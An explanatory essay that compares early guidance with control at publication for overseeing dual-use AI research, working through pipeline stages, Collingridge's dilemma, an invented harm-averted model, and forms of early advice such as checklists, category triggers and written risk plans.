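# When to intervene on risky AI research: early guidance compared with control at publication

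## At which points can someone step in on a risky AI project?

Oversight of AI research means examining it for the harm it might do, and changing, limiting or stopping the work where that harm looks serious. Supervisors, funders, ethics committees, employers, conference reviewers and journal editors all take part, at different stages and with different powers. Much of the public argument has been about the last stage, just before a paper or model is released. Since about 2019, some researchers have asked whether more of the effort should come at the beginning, before the people doing the work have decided what to build.

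### Dual-use research and the sources of harm

Most of the worry concerns dual-use research, which has good aims but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. For the life sciences, the World Health Organization (WHO) defines it as work "intended for benefit but which might be misapplied to do harm". In export law, "dual-use" instead describes items with both civilian and military applications.

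In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) set aside the military sense of "dual use". They also reject the loosest sense, which covers anything with a bad use, because it would include kitchen knives, and it would be strange to blame a knife manufacturer for a stabbing. They adopt the definition in the Fink Report, published by the US National Research Council in 2004. It covers research that, on present knowledge, "could reasonably lead to" knowledge, products or technologies that people could directly divert, or that threaten public health, the environment or national security. This definition is still elastic enough that Grinbaum and Adomaitis would apply it to powerful generative AI research, including research on language models.

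To make the kinds of harm easier to tell apart, suppose a university team wants to train a model that guesses how outgoing someone is from a photograph of their face. The team hopes to help psychologists who study first impressions.

Some harm can happen during the research itself. A team might copy a hundred thousand portraits from social media without asking anyone, or store them badly and leak them. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which quotes researchers in a neighbouring field, finds that research can harm people, computer systems, companies, the environment and the researchers themselves. One participant refuses to do certain blockchain studies because they damage the environment.

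Someone may also misuse an artefact, which is a usable product of research such as code, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For example, an employer might download the team's weights and use them to sort job applicants by face. Even without malice, the employer can harm applicants by using a poor tool carelessly.

Someone may also misuse the idea itself. A firm without access to the team's files could read that the method works, and roughly how, and train its own version. In its advice on release, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, lists the research insight separately from the data, model, code and interface. It warns that in some cases merely announcing a new capability could be dangerous.

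A remedy for one of these harms may not help with another. Asking the people in the photographs for consent does not stop the employer. Withholding the weights would, but it leaves the rival firm free to train its own model. Harm done during the work has mostly ended by the time a conference reviewer reads about it, so rejecting the paper can only punish the team and perhaps deter the next one.

University ethics committees traditionally review how researchers treat the people they study, not how the research affects wider society, according to *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI. The report's examples of controversial projects that passed institutional review include image-recognition work claiming to identify homosexuality or criminality. Such work can pass review because a team can handle its photographs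 properly and still produce something that others should not have.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

The research pipeline is the sequence from idea through funding, design, experiments, internal clearance and submission to publication and release. Revill, in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, divides it into a cycle of five stages that ends in product development, while *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020) uses only design, development and deployment. A finer division is more useful for identifying who can step in, because the person in charge changes at nearly every step.

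While the face project is still just an idea, a colleague can ask why the team wants to use faces at all, and the team would lose only an afternoon's work by dropping the plan. When the team applies for a grant, the funder sees the aims, the budget and a rough plan, and can refuse or attach conditions. Some conditions can make it harder to limit risk. Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a team that discovers halfway through that part of its work is risky to publish, when its grant requires it to publish everything openly.

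During design, the team chooses its photographs, its method and exactly what it will predict. If the work studies people, an ethics committee may have to approve it. In the United States, this committee is usually called an institutional review board (IRB), and it protects the people being studied.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and two partners wrote six mock applications for such committees to practise on, which show roughly what information a reviewer has at this point. The form covers the project's purpose, its data and methods, consent, privacy and security, and any other harm to people, society or the environment. In one application, an imaginary team wants to study how false medical claims about sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical, spread online. The team has not yet decided which websites it will use. It plans to identify the most active spreaders automatically and link each person's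 accounts across sites. This seems to conflict with its promise, in the section on harms, that the work will create no tools that others could repurpose for surveillance. A committee member who notices the conflict can ask for a different method before there is anything to misuse.

Once experiments begin, the team learns things it could not have known when it applied for review. A model built to guess from faces who is outgoing may turn out to be bad at that but unexpectedly good at guessing who is ill. Outsiders seldom hear of such findings at this stage because most committees review a project only once, before it starts. The Ada Lovelace Institute names the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for AI and data science, as an exception that holds reviews at several stages.

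At internal clearance, an employer reads the draft before anyone outside does. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes Google's published position that it reviews the potential for abuse before releasing research. Google says it considers the balance of benefit and risk, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the harm. Our invented team is at a university, so it would probably skip this step.

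Researchers may then post a preprint, a version that goes online before peer review. A conference that later rejects the paper cannot make the idea private again. Publishers in biology face the same problem. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, a report of a meeting with journal and preprint publishers in September 2025, lists alternative publication routes among the weak points.

Conference reviewers and journal editors can reject a finished paper, ask for changes, or seek expert advice. In the life sciences, many editors check for dual-use risk, but WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes the checks as voluntary and not yet consistent. The last point at which someone can step in is the release of code or weights, which need not happen on the day of publication or at all. The team could choose staged release (publishing the code or weights in steps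 and watching for misuse between them) or structured access (letting vetted or monitored users work with the code or weights without receiving a copy).

| Stage | Who decides | What they know by then | What they can still change | What sanction they hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researcher, perhaps a supervisor | The aim and little else | Everything, including whether to start | A supervisor's veto, if there is one |
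| Funding | The funder | Aims, budget, a rough plan | Scope and terms of the grant | Refusing or holding back money |
| Design | The team; an ethics committee for some work | Planned data and methods | Data, consent, what the model predicts | Refusing approval |
| Experiments | The team | Early results and surprises | Later experiments | Usually none from outside |
| Internal clearance | The employer | Full results and a draft | Contents of the paper, plans for release | Forbidding submission or release |
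| Preprint | The authors | Full results | Whether and when to post | The preprint site can decline the paper |
| Conference submission | Reviewers and chairs | The work as the authors describe it | Text and promised safeguards | Rejection, or acceptance on conditions |
| Publication | Editors and publishers | The paper and the reviews | Detail and timing | Refusal, delay, cuts |
| Release of code or weights | The authors, their employer or the hosting site | What the artefact can do | Who gets it, when and in what form | Withholding access, removing files |

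The order is less fixed than a table suggests. A company may build a product while its researchers are still writing the paper. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, less than a year passed between the first research on generating images from text, in 2020 and 2021, and the first commercial services.

Automation blurs the stages further. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes systems that search the literature, propose designs, plan experiments, choose equipment and control automated laboratories, and it attributes the distinctive danger to combining those steps in one system. If software runs from idea to result without a handover, no human is involved between stages unless someone has deliberately added a stopping point.

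### Guidance and gates

Early guidance means the advice, examples and consultation that researchers receive before they make the main choices of a project. Researchers are free to ignore guidance. A gate is a point at which work cannot continue until someone approves it. Publication control means withholding, delaying or editing finished results, or limiting access to them.

Early guidance differs from publication control both in when it happens and in whether researchers have to comply. These two features can vary separately, since an ethics committee can block a project early and a reviewer who suggests another paragraph on risks is giving optional advice late. If projects with early guidance turned out better, the reason might be that the help came early, or that it was only advice and so gave researchers no reason to hide anything. Evidence about ethics committees is relevant to the effect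 of timing but of little use for judging the effect of advice.

A gate also needs a rule that different people would apply in the same way. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) says that American biology policy has often lacked one. The policy asks scientists whether they can "reasonably" anticipate that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, and people without the right expertise are left to interpret the question. Guidance can be that vague and still work, but only if the researcher is willing to listen and has the judgment to apply it.

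How far to trust that judgement is disputed. Partnership on AI asks whether researchers, who rarely have training in risk assessment, are the right people to assess their own work. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that bias and limited knowledge make scientists prone to mistakes when they weigh risk against benefit, so others should share the task. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, adds that focusing on what researchers meant to do overlooks the risks that arise when other people repurpose the work. The team with the face model, for example, knows better than anyone how accurate the model is but may know nothing about how employers hire.

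### Where the question comes from

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing possible malicious uses. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a way to get attention. Later that year, Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that people could also intervene before release. They suggested that assessing risks at the start of a project might threaten openness less, because a team could drop or monitor dangerous work before there was anything to keep secret. They acknowledged that this is difficult because much AI research develops very general abilities, and nobody can list in advance how people will use them.

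The fullest early attempt at common rules was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper that followed two years of meetings with researchers, companies and publishers. It made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers: what the work adds and why they did it, what might follow from it, and how much computing it took.
2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
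3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in the pipeline, including when ideas are first taking shape.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify negative consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may carry serious risk.

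The white paper concentrated on publication and largely left out conception, funding and product development. The third recommendation is an exception because it applies earlier in a project. Partnership on AI meant it to cover anything from regular conversations to a standard process of review and approval. The white paper predicted that if teams dealt with the dangers of their work early on, publication venues "should rarely need to withhold" a paper because of its possible consequences. The sixth recommendation covered the cases that earlier review missed.

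Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, also argues that measures have to come early in the research because AI is so hard to govern. Brenneis recommends checklists, pre-registration (recording a study's plan before it starts) and ethics committees, a list that again mixes advice with checks a project must pass.

The prediction depends almost entirely on its condition, that a team has already dealt with the risk. If it has, a conference has little left to object to. Partnership on AI offered examples but did not measure how often teams can deal with a risk in advance. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, after it picked up abusive language from users. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew an image dataset whose labels included slurs. In both cases the fault was in something its makers could have built differently, and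 an earlier conversation would plausibly have helped.

Another of its examples fits the prediction much less well. In June 2020 a large group of researchers wrote to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer said that it had only been considering the paper and had rejected it. But the researchers had also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. They objected to the research question itself, so changing the dataset would not have satisfied them. Early advice could have helped only by persuading the authors to study something else.

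Guidance given before researchers make a project's main choices might settle most of the concerns that would otherwise surface when the work is finished, but this claim needs testing. Useful evidence would come from projects that changed course after early advice, and from the concerns that still reached reviewers when a team had followed such advice. A small number of withheld papers would not prove the claim, since conferences may withhold few papers simply because they seldom try.

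## Why might acting early work better than acting late, and when would it not?

The team with the face model would lose only an afternoon's work if it dropped its plan at the idea stage. A year later, it would have to give up a dataset, a trained model and probably a chapter of someone's doctoral thesis.

### What gets harder with time

Teams resist late intervention more than early intervention partly because they have more to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper will be worth 10 to a team and will take 8 in effort. Giving it up at the start loses the team a net gain of 2. Giving it up once the paper is written loses the full 10, because the effort has already been spent. So even a team that ignores its sunk costs (what it has spent and cannot get back) has five times as much reason to resist at the end. Most people do not ignore sunk costs, so they resist even more.

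Researchers also face career pressure when they submit a paper. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) examines a rule that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced in 2020. The rule required authors to describe the possible social consequences of their work. Prunkl and colleagues expect authors working to a deadline to put the paper ahead of this statement. Some have employers with a commercial interest in playing down risks, and others will fall into motivated reasoning, finding arguments for what they already want to believe. Early review is subject to similar pressures, since grant applicants want the money and funders tend to ask about benefits on their forms.

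Technical choices also become harder to change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes design as the stage that fixes the basic architecture of an AI agent, a system that pursues goals and uses tools with some independence. It warns that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink greatly after deployment. In *Upstream Dual-Use*, Grasso (2026) offers a similar hypothesis about modelling and training but does not test it. The hypothesis is that whoever picks the data, the labels and the measure of success decides what a model can respond to, and that those choices are hard to reopen once institutions treat the model's outputs as reliable. In the face project, for example, if the team labels people as outgoing because strangers thought they looked it, every later user inherits the strangers' judgement.

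Late review is least able to address harm done during the research. In 2015, for example, two researchers submitted a study of internet censorship to SIGCOMM, a computer-networking conference. They had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to check which websites they could reach. Prunkl and colleagues report that the programme committee debated at length, then published the article with a statement at the top flagging the problem.

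*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) extends the reasoning to systems in which one failure sets off others. In such systems, someone who acts early on limited information might prevent a harm that someone who waits to learn more could no longer stop. The case for intervening can therefore weaken even as the evidence improves.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for acting early assumes that somebody can see the problem early. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that usually nobody can. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints his shortest version of the argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

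*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets this out as a formal argument. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences or react to them as they appear. Predictions are unreliable, and by the time people react the technology has become rigid, so control fails either way. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now the trouble is obvious, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that more people come to have an interest in keeping a technology, and they obstruct control.

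Collingridge gave up on prediction but thought people could still control technology by choosing kinds that they could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out badly. His suggestions, which Genus and Stirling review in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, include keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, moving in small steps and avoiding very large units with long lead times. An AI team could follow this advice by first offering its model through a service that it can switch off, since it cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

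Croy doubts that monitoring for mistakes and keeping alternatives available can work without some prediction. Both cost money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent or severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little people can foresee, because the effects of some new technologies are easier to predict than others. An electric car in 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

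This reply applies to much AI research, since many projects resemble earlier ones. A team that wants to infer a private trait from photographs is closer to 1990 than to 1908, and its reviewers can look up what happened to similar work. A team with a new way of training every kind of network can predict much less, and Prunkl and colleagues call the uses of such foundational research notoriously difficult to foresee.

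Collingridge was also writing about whole technologies, whose effects become visible once they are in wide use, while a conference reviewer reads about a method that hardly anyone has used yet. The reviewer knows more than an early adviser about how well the method works, but both have to guess who will use it and for what. Waiting until publication to review research therefore gives up much of the control without providing all of the knowledge.

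The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls governments' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. An early rule may become as hard to undo as an early technical choice. Advice to a single team carries less of this risk because there is no rule to repeal.

A British trial by Owen and Goldberg, which Prunkl and colleagues recount, shows how little researchers foresee when left to themselves. Nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list any environmental, health, social or other effects that their projects might have. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said that they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out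 of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. The trial is evidence against relying on self-assessment alone, but it also suggests that advice could help, because an adviser could supply what most applicants lacked.

### Anticipation and midstream modulation

In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten call for anticipation, which means working through a range of possible consequences, including unintended ones, without claiming to know which will happen. The face team needs only to consider that some employers might want its model, not predict which ones, and to keep the weights on its own servers until it knows more. Stilgoe and colleagues pair anticipation with responsiveness, the capacity to change direction as values and circumstances change, without which a team can identify risks but not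 act on them.

Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public consultations have often stayed marginal because the people in charge made the key commitments elsewhere, sometimes earlier. Someone who joins the face project at the design stage can argue about the photographs, but the grant may already have committed the project to studying faces.

In *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham proposed intervening while research is under way. They call decisions about what research to authorise "upstream", decisions about how to carry it out "midstream", and decisions about whether to adopt the results "downstream". In midstream modulation, scientists and engineers adjust their own research with wider social aims in view, within the laboratory's existing constraints and ideally together with outsiders.

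Researchers already adjust their work constantly, in group meetings and after peer review. Fisher and colleagues propose that researchers first notice these adjustments and what shapes them, and only then try to steer them towards a goal. The appeal of this approach is that researchers get information while the work is still fairly easy to change. If the face model turns out to be good at guessing who is ill, the team can decide that week whether to pursue the finding, whereas a conference reviewer would learn of it months later.

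Fisher and Mahajan tried this in a university laboratory. According to the summary on *nanotechnology and society*, the sessions did not hamper the research, and the experimenters tried only to make people aware that they could decide differently. One researcher still changed several decisions. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a changed decision is not always a safer one. Fisher and colleagues expect few real opportunities to change course, and think the method will work best alongside earlier and later measures. Ethics committees could provide some of the outside help. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report recommends that committees review projects at several stages.

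### A simple model

A short formula helps to show what the disagreement turns on:

Harm averted = number of risky projects × harm per project × coverage × detection rate × share of harm still avoidable

Coverage is the share of risky projects that reviewers see. The detection rate is the share of those projects in which they spot the danger. The last term is how much of the harm a change at that stage can still prevent.

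The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 projects, 10 are risky, and each risky project would do 100 units of harm if nobody intervened, for a total of 1,000 units.

| | Early review | Late review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 80% |
| Share of harm still avoidable | 80% | 25% |
| Harm averted | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 192 units | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 100 units |

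In this example, early reviewers miss most of the dangerous projects they read but still prevent nearly twice as much harm as reviewers at publication. Collingridge's objection is about the detection rate. By the formula, early review loses its advantage if that rate falls below about 21%. The grant applicants in the British trial would probably not have reached 21%, since none of them named a future effect on society, but people with specialist help might.

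The result is just as sensitive to the last term. With everything else unchanged, late review averts more harm than early guidance once it can still prevent more than 48% of the harm. How much it can prevent depends on where the harm comes from. If nearly all the danger lies in the face model's weights, and withholding them would prevent 90% of it, late review would avert 360 units. It would avert nothing if the harm came from how the team collected its photographs.

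Misuse of the idea itself is hard to prevent at either stage. Persuading one team to drop a project prevents little if another team is about to do the same work, so 80% would be far too high for a result that several groups are pursuing.

### False alarms and the case for advice

Reviewers also flag some safe projects. Suppose early reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the safe projects they read, and late reviewers, who have the finished paper, wrongly flag only 3%. On average, the early reviewers correctly flag 2.4 risky projects, but they also flag about 59 of the 594 safe ones they read, so only about 4% of their flags are right. The late reviewers flag 4 risky projects and about 15 safe ones, so about 21% of their flags are right.

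Most flags are false alarms because the base rate, the share of all projects that are risky, is only 1% in this example. With so many safe projects, even a modest error rate produces more false flags than correct ones, even when reviewers are good at detecting the dangerous projects. Concentrating on riskier fields helps a lot. In a field where one project in ten was risky, reviewers with the same skill would be right in about 31% of early flags and 75% of late ones. Reviewing more broadly has the opposite effect. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests that human oversight may be unable to keep up with the number of AI systems, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. Automated screening of research proposals would cover more projects but also produce more false alarms.

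The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If every early flag stopped a project, reviewers would end about 25 safe projects for each risky one. That would do more harm than good if losing a safe project harmed society by more than about 3 units. A late gate would block just under 4 safe papers for each risky one, and would do more good than harm until the harm from each blocked paper reached nearly 7 units. But if each early flag led only to an hour's conversation, the conversations would take 62 hours in total and the safe projects would continue.

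On these numbers, it is better to give advice early, when most warnings are wrong, and leave binding decisions until reviewers know more. Tone matters for the same reason. Williams-Jones warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as a moral accusation, which shuts down discussion and can create a culture of silence. Early reviewers who accused people would be wrong 96% of the time, and researchers who expected this would stop sharing information with them.

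Early advice only helps if researchers follow it, which the 192 units do not account for. If the late gate is binding and the early advice is not, researchers would have to follow about 52% of the correct early warnings for early review to still do better.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. It surveyed 54 papers on language-model agents that attack computer systems on their own. Of these, 57% recognised that the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Even among the 31 papers that recognised the problem, 77% reported none. These researchers had not received early advice, and some may have taken precautions that they did not write down, so the figures do not measure how often researchers would follow a warning. They do give a reason not to take 52% for granted.

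Waiting is also a mistake for some projects. If each risky project did ten times as much harm, an early gate would be worth having as long as each safe project lost was worth less than about 32 units. Williams-Jones similarly argues that oversight should be stronger where the risk is greater. The binding decision should also come before the work starts if the work itself can do harm, as in experiments on people.

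### Using both stages

Early and late review can be used together. Early review leaves 808 of the 1,000 units. If late review removes a tenth of what remains, as it did when working alone, it averts another 81, for a combined total of about 273. This is less than 192 plus 100 because early review has already prevented some of the harm that late review would have prevented.

The calculation assumes that the two successes are independent, so that late reviewers are as likely to catch a project that early reviewers missed as one that they caught. Often this will not be true, because both groups may recognise familiar dangers such as surveillance and overlook the same unfamiliar ones. If the projects late reviewers caught included every one that early reviewers had caught, and only the remainder were new, the total would drop to about 244. Gaps in coverage can overlap too, since a team that avoids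 ethics committees may also post its paper online without submitting it anywhere. Late reviewers may also check a project less carefully when they see that a committee has approved it.

Late reviewers might instead concentrate on projects the first review missed, if they have different expertise or a note from the early reviewers about what to check. If they caught only those projects, the total would be 292.

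Nobody knows most of the real values. Coverage is the easiest to measure, because institutions can count what they review. Detection is harder, because a danger that reviewers miss may never be discovered. One way to estimate it would be to mix mock applications containing known faults with real ones and count how many faults the reviewers notice. The result would probably vary between committees, since Prunkl and colleagues cite many studies in which IRBs differed widely in their decisions. Estimates of harm per project are close to guesswork, and an average would mislead if one project in several thousand caused most of the damage. Measuring the share of harm that is still avoidable would require knowing what would have happened without the intervention, including whether another team would have done the same work. Funders and conferences can at least count how often projects change after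 review, but that count doesn't measure how much harm the changes prevented.

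## What can guidance do for researchers before they start?

Early advice is worth giving if researchers would act on it and would not have thought of it themselves. *That's important, but...* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examines both points through interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Half were professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. All had built working systems, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas.

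All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but they themselves did so only when a grant application, an ethics committee or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none.

The same researchers were quite willing to change course once they saw a problem. Eighteen had experienced unintended consequences of their own work, and 13 of them said this had affected later decisions. Three ended a project or dropped an idea, three adjusted their current project, and five went to experts for help. But they usually discovered problems only after they had something for people to test or use. One learned of a problem from Reddit comments on a video about the project, and later changed research topics.

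Several researchers had not looked for harms earlier because they assumed there was no need. Some relied on their IRB, although the US rule governing IRBs bars them from considering effects on society at large. Some thought research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm, and others thought nobody would bother to misuse a prototype. Students expected their advisers to notice problems, while several professors believed ethics courses had already prepared the students. Advisers did sometimes notice problems, and one turned down a student's idea early in the doctorate because people could misuse it.

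The researchers also said they did not know how to look for problems. They asked for guidelines, checklists, papers that had handled the question well, and a collection of past mistakes.

The interviews are several years old, and a sample of twenty people chosen for variety cannot show how common these habits are. But people who agree to such an interview are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so it is more striking that none of them planned ahead.

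Guidance could correct the wrong assumptions and supply the missing methods, but it would not relieve the pressure to publish quickly, which the researchers also blamed. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) found a similar mix of problems among 25 researchers at private companies. Some misunderstood what societal impact meant or had nobody to help them assess it. Others worked in organisations that put innovation and speed first, which a better checklist would do little to change.

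### The main forms of guidance

The simplest kind of help is a list of questions. The *Dual-Use Quickscan* is a web-based list that life scientists can use to assess the dual-use potential of their own research. *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, from BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, suggests asking who would benefit if a planned dataset, tool or benchmark became public. If the answer includes people who might misuse it, the team needs a plan for controlled access or should reconsider the project. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) gives grant applicants questions such as whose interests a project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

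The team with the face model could answer BlueDot's question in a few minutes. Psychologists would benefit, and so would an employer who wanted to sort applicants. But a list of questions is limited by what researchers already know, so a team that has never thought about employers can answer every question honestly and still miss them.

Guidance that names categories of research requires less imagination from researchers, because they only have to recognise which type of project they have. If a university listed "inferring a private trait from someone's face" as work that calls for a consultation, a team planning such a project would know to ask for one as soon as the project had a title.

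Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose two triggers for a review of the risks and benefits of AI models trained on biological data. The review would be voluntary at first. It would start if developers could reasonably expect their model to have a "capability of concern", such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible, or if they planned to use pathogen data that a proposed classification treats as sensitive.

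The data trigger is easier to apply, because developers can look up the classification instead of judging what is "reasonable". Even so, developers of biological models often have some idea of what a model will do because they build it for one specific purpose, whereas the makers of a general-purpose language model often discover its abilities only after training. Categories also have to be narrow. According to Hanke and colleagues, most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, so a broad trigger would mainly delay harmless work.

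A precedent is a past case together with the decision and the reasons for it. One researcher interviewed by Do and colleagues already looked for precedents in similar papers, but their authors often had not documented any problems. Hanke and colleagues suggest an anonymised registry of review decisions, where a team could see how others had handled a similar model. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives worked examples of the people that different kinds of security study might affect. Its authors took these examples only from their own papers, to avoid concerns about bias or blame.

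The reasons given in a precedent are more useful than the decision alone. Suppose an earlier team kept a face model private because employers had asked for copies. A new team building a face model has the same problem. But if the earlier team kept it private because the photographs showed hospital patients, the case has little bearing on a project that uses photographs of volunteers.

Some questions need a person to answer them. *We come in PEACE*, from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, describes the school's plan for what amounts to an ethics help desk. Researchers first work out whom a technology might affect and record the results in a report they can update at any time. They can then discuss the report with an ethics board with members from fields such as law and bioethics. Consulting the board is voluntary, and Katharina Reinecke, who leads the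 project, calls it "low-friction, low-stakes".

A help desk gives a doctoral student advice beyond a single adviser's opinion, but it doesn't help researchers who see no reason to ask. A list of categories could show them when a conversation is worthwhile. Help desks may also be hard to staff. Hanke and colleagues warn that reviewers of biological AI need to understand AI, biosecurity and national security, and that very few people understand all three.

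The most demanding form of guidance is a written risk plan. Before starting, the team records what it will release, to whom, and what results would change that decision. This is close to the pre-registration that Brenneis recommends. Hanke and colleagues suggest that developers make "if-then" commitments, such as offering a finished model only through structured access if tests show that it has a specified dangerous capability. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) applies the same idea to governments, matching the capabilities of biological AI tools to policy responses that officials can prepare in advance.

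The face team might write that it will publish the paper and the code, keep the weights on its own servers, and stop to take advice if the model turns out to be good at guessing who is ill. The team would then have argued about what to do before anyone had a paper to lose. But a plan cannot cover what nobody foresaw, and a team can quietly rewrite a plan that no one else has seen. Leaving a copy with the department or the funder would make secret changes harder.

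### A guide for AI with biological sequences

*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026), published in December, advises people who apply AI to biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. It adapts an existing process that institutions use to assess dual-use risk into practical steps for individual researchers, research groups and institutions. The process has three phases: identification, risk–benefit analysis, and iterative review and decision.

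Suppose a laboratory wants an AI model to suggest vaccine proteins that keep longer without refrigeration. In the identification phase, the laboratory finds out whether the project raises a dual-use concern, for which it could use the two triggers that Hanke and colleagues propose. The intended capability is harmless, but the planned training data include sequences from a virus that infects people, and the laboratory discovers that these count as sensitive.

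In the risk–benefit phase, the laboratory weighs the model's potential benefits against its potential for misuse. Hanke and colleagues propose that reviewers also consider whether a less risky approach could bring similar benefits. For example, the laboratory might not need the viral sequences. Hanke and colleagues report that the developers of several biological models left out some viral data, which made the models worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving their general performance. Leaving data out takes little effort before training. It offers less protection if the developers publish the weights, because other people can then train the model further on the missing data.

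Under iterative review and decision, the laboratory would return to these questions as results came in and decide each time whether to continue, change the plan or stop. The European Virus Archive (2024), which supplies virus samples to researchers, recommends a similar cycle in its dual-use guidelines. That cycle has six steps, including separate ones for identifying the people with a stake in the work and for choosing safeguards.

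The risk–benefit phase is probably the hardest to do well. Hattab acknowledges that people still dispute how much AI lowers the barriers to misuse, and Hanke and colleagues know of no method for assessing the benefits of biological AI models. With so little agreement about risks or benefits, a laboratory that wants to go ahead can usually find a way to justify it. An outside reader would make this harder, but Hattab's approach relies partly on researchers governing themselves.

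### From recognising a risk to reducing it

Researchers who identify a risk may still do nothing about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 57% recognised dual use but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Under its fairly strict definition, a countermeasure meant restricting access to the work, reporting a weakness to someone who could fix it, or giving defenders advice specific to this kind of agent. General carelessness does not explain the gap, because 91% of the papers described precautions that protected the experiment or its immediate target. The researchers had thought about safety, but mainly about accidents in their own tests.

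Papers that recognised dual use were somewhat more likely to help defenders. Of these, 52% offered at least general advice, compared with 9% of the others. For concrete countermeasures the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Papers that recognised dual use were not more likely to withhold code or prompts. Among papers whose authors had released theirs, 70% recognised dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Perhaps authors feel more need to discuss misuse when they are about to release something.

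Happe and Cito also counted much more generously. They assumed that authors who had not mentioned releasing code were withholding it for safety, and they accepted general advice as a countermeasure. Even then, only 70% of the papers qualified.

Safeguards are also rare in biological AI. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models. Most of those models probably did not need any, so the figure is less alarming than it looks.

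Happe and Cito conclude that asking authors to identify who might be harmed is not enough. They would instead ask, "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" The second half is useful because some risk usually remains, and a team that has to write it down cannot let readers assume there is none.

If recognizing a risk changes little on its own, guidance has to include more about what to do next. For each type of risk, it could list the available safeguards, what they cost, and when it becomes too late to use them. A team could then choose a safeguard, put someone in charge of it, and decide what result would make them stop or ask for help.

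Someone should also check whether the chosen safeguard would have any practical effect. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. The developers know that doctors might rely on it too much, so they adopt the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgement. A reviewer might reasonably ask how the design would achieve that.

Recent work on tools for researchers has focused more on noticing harms than on preventing them. Deng and colleagues' assessment template is a partial exception because it also covers how to address a harm. They designed it with 25 company researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing, and then 15 interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week. The trial found both strengths and limitations, but a week was only long enough to test whether people could use the template,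 not whether it changed their projects.

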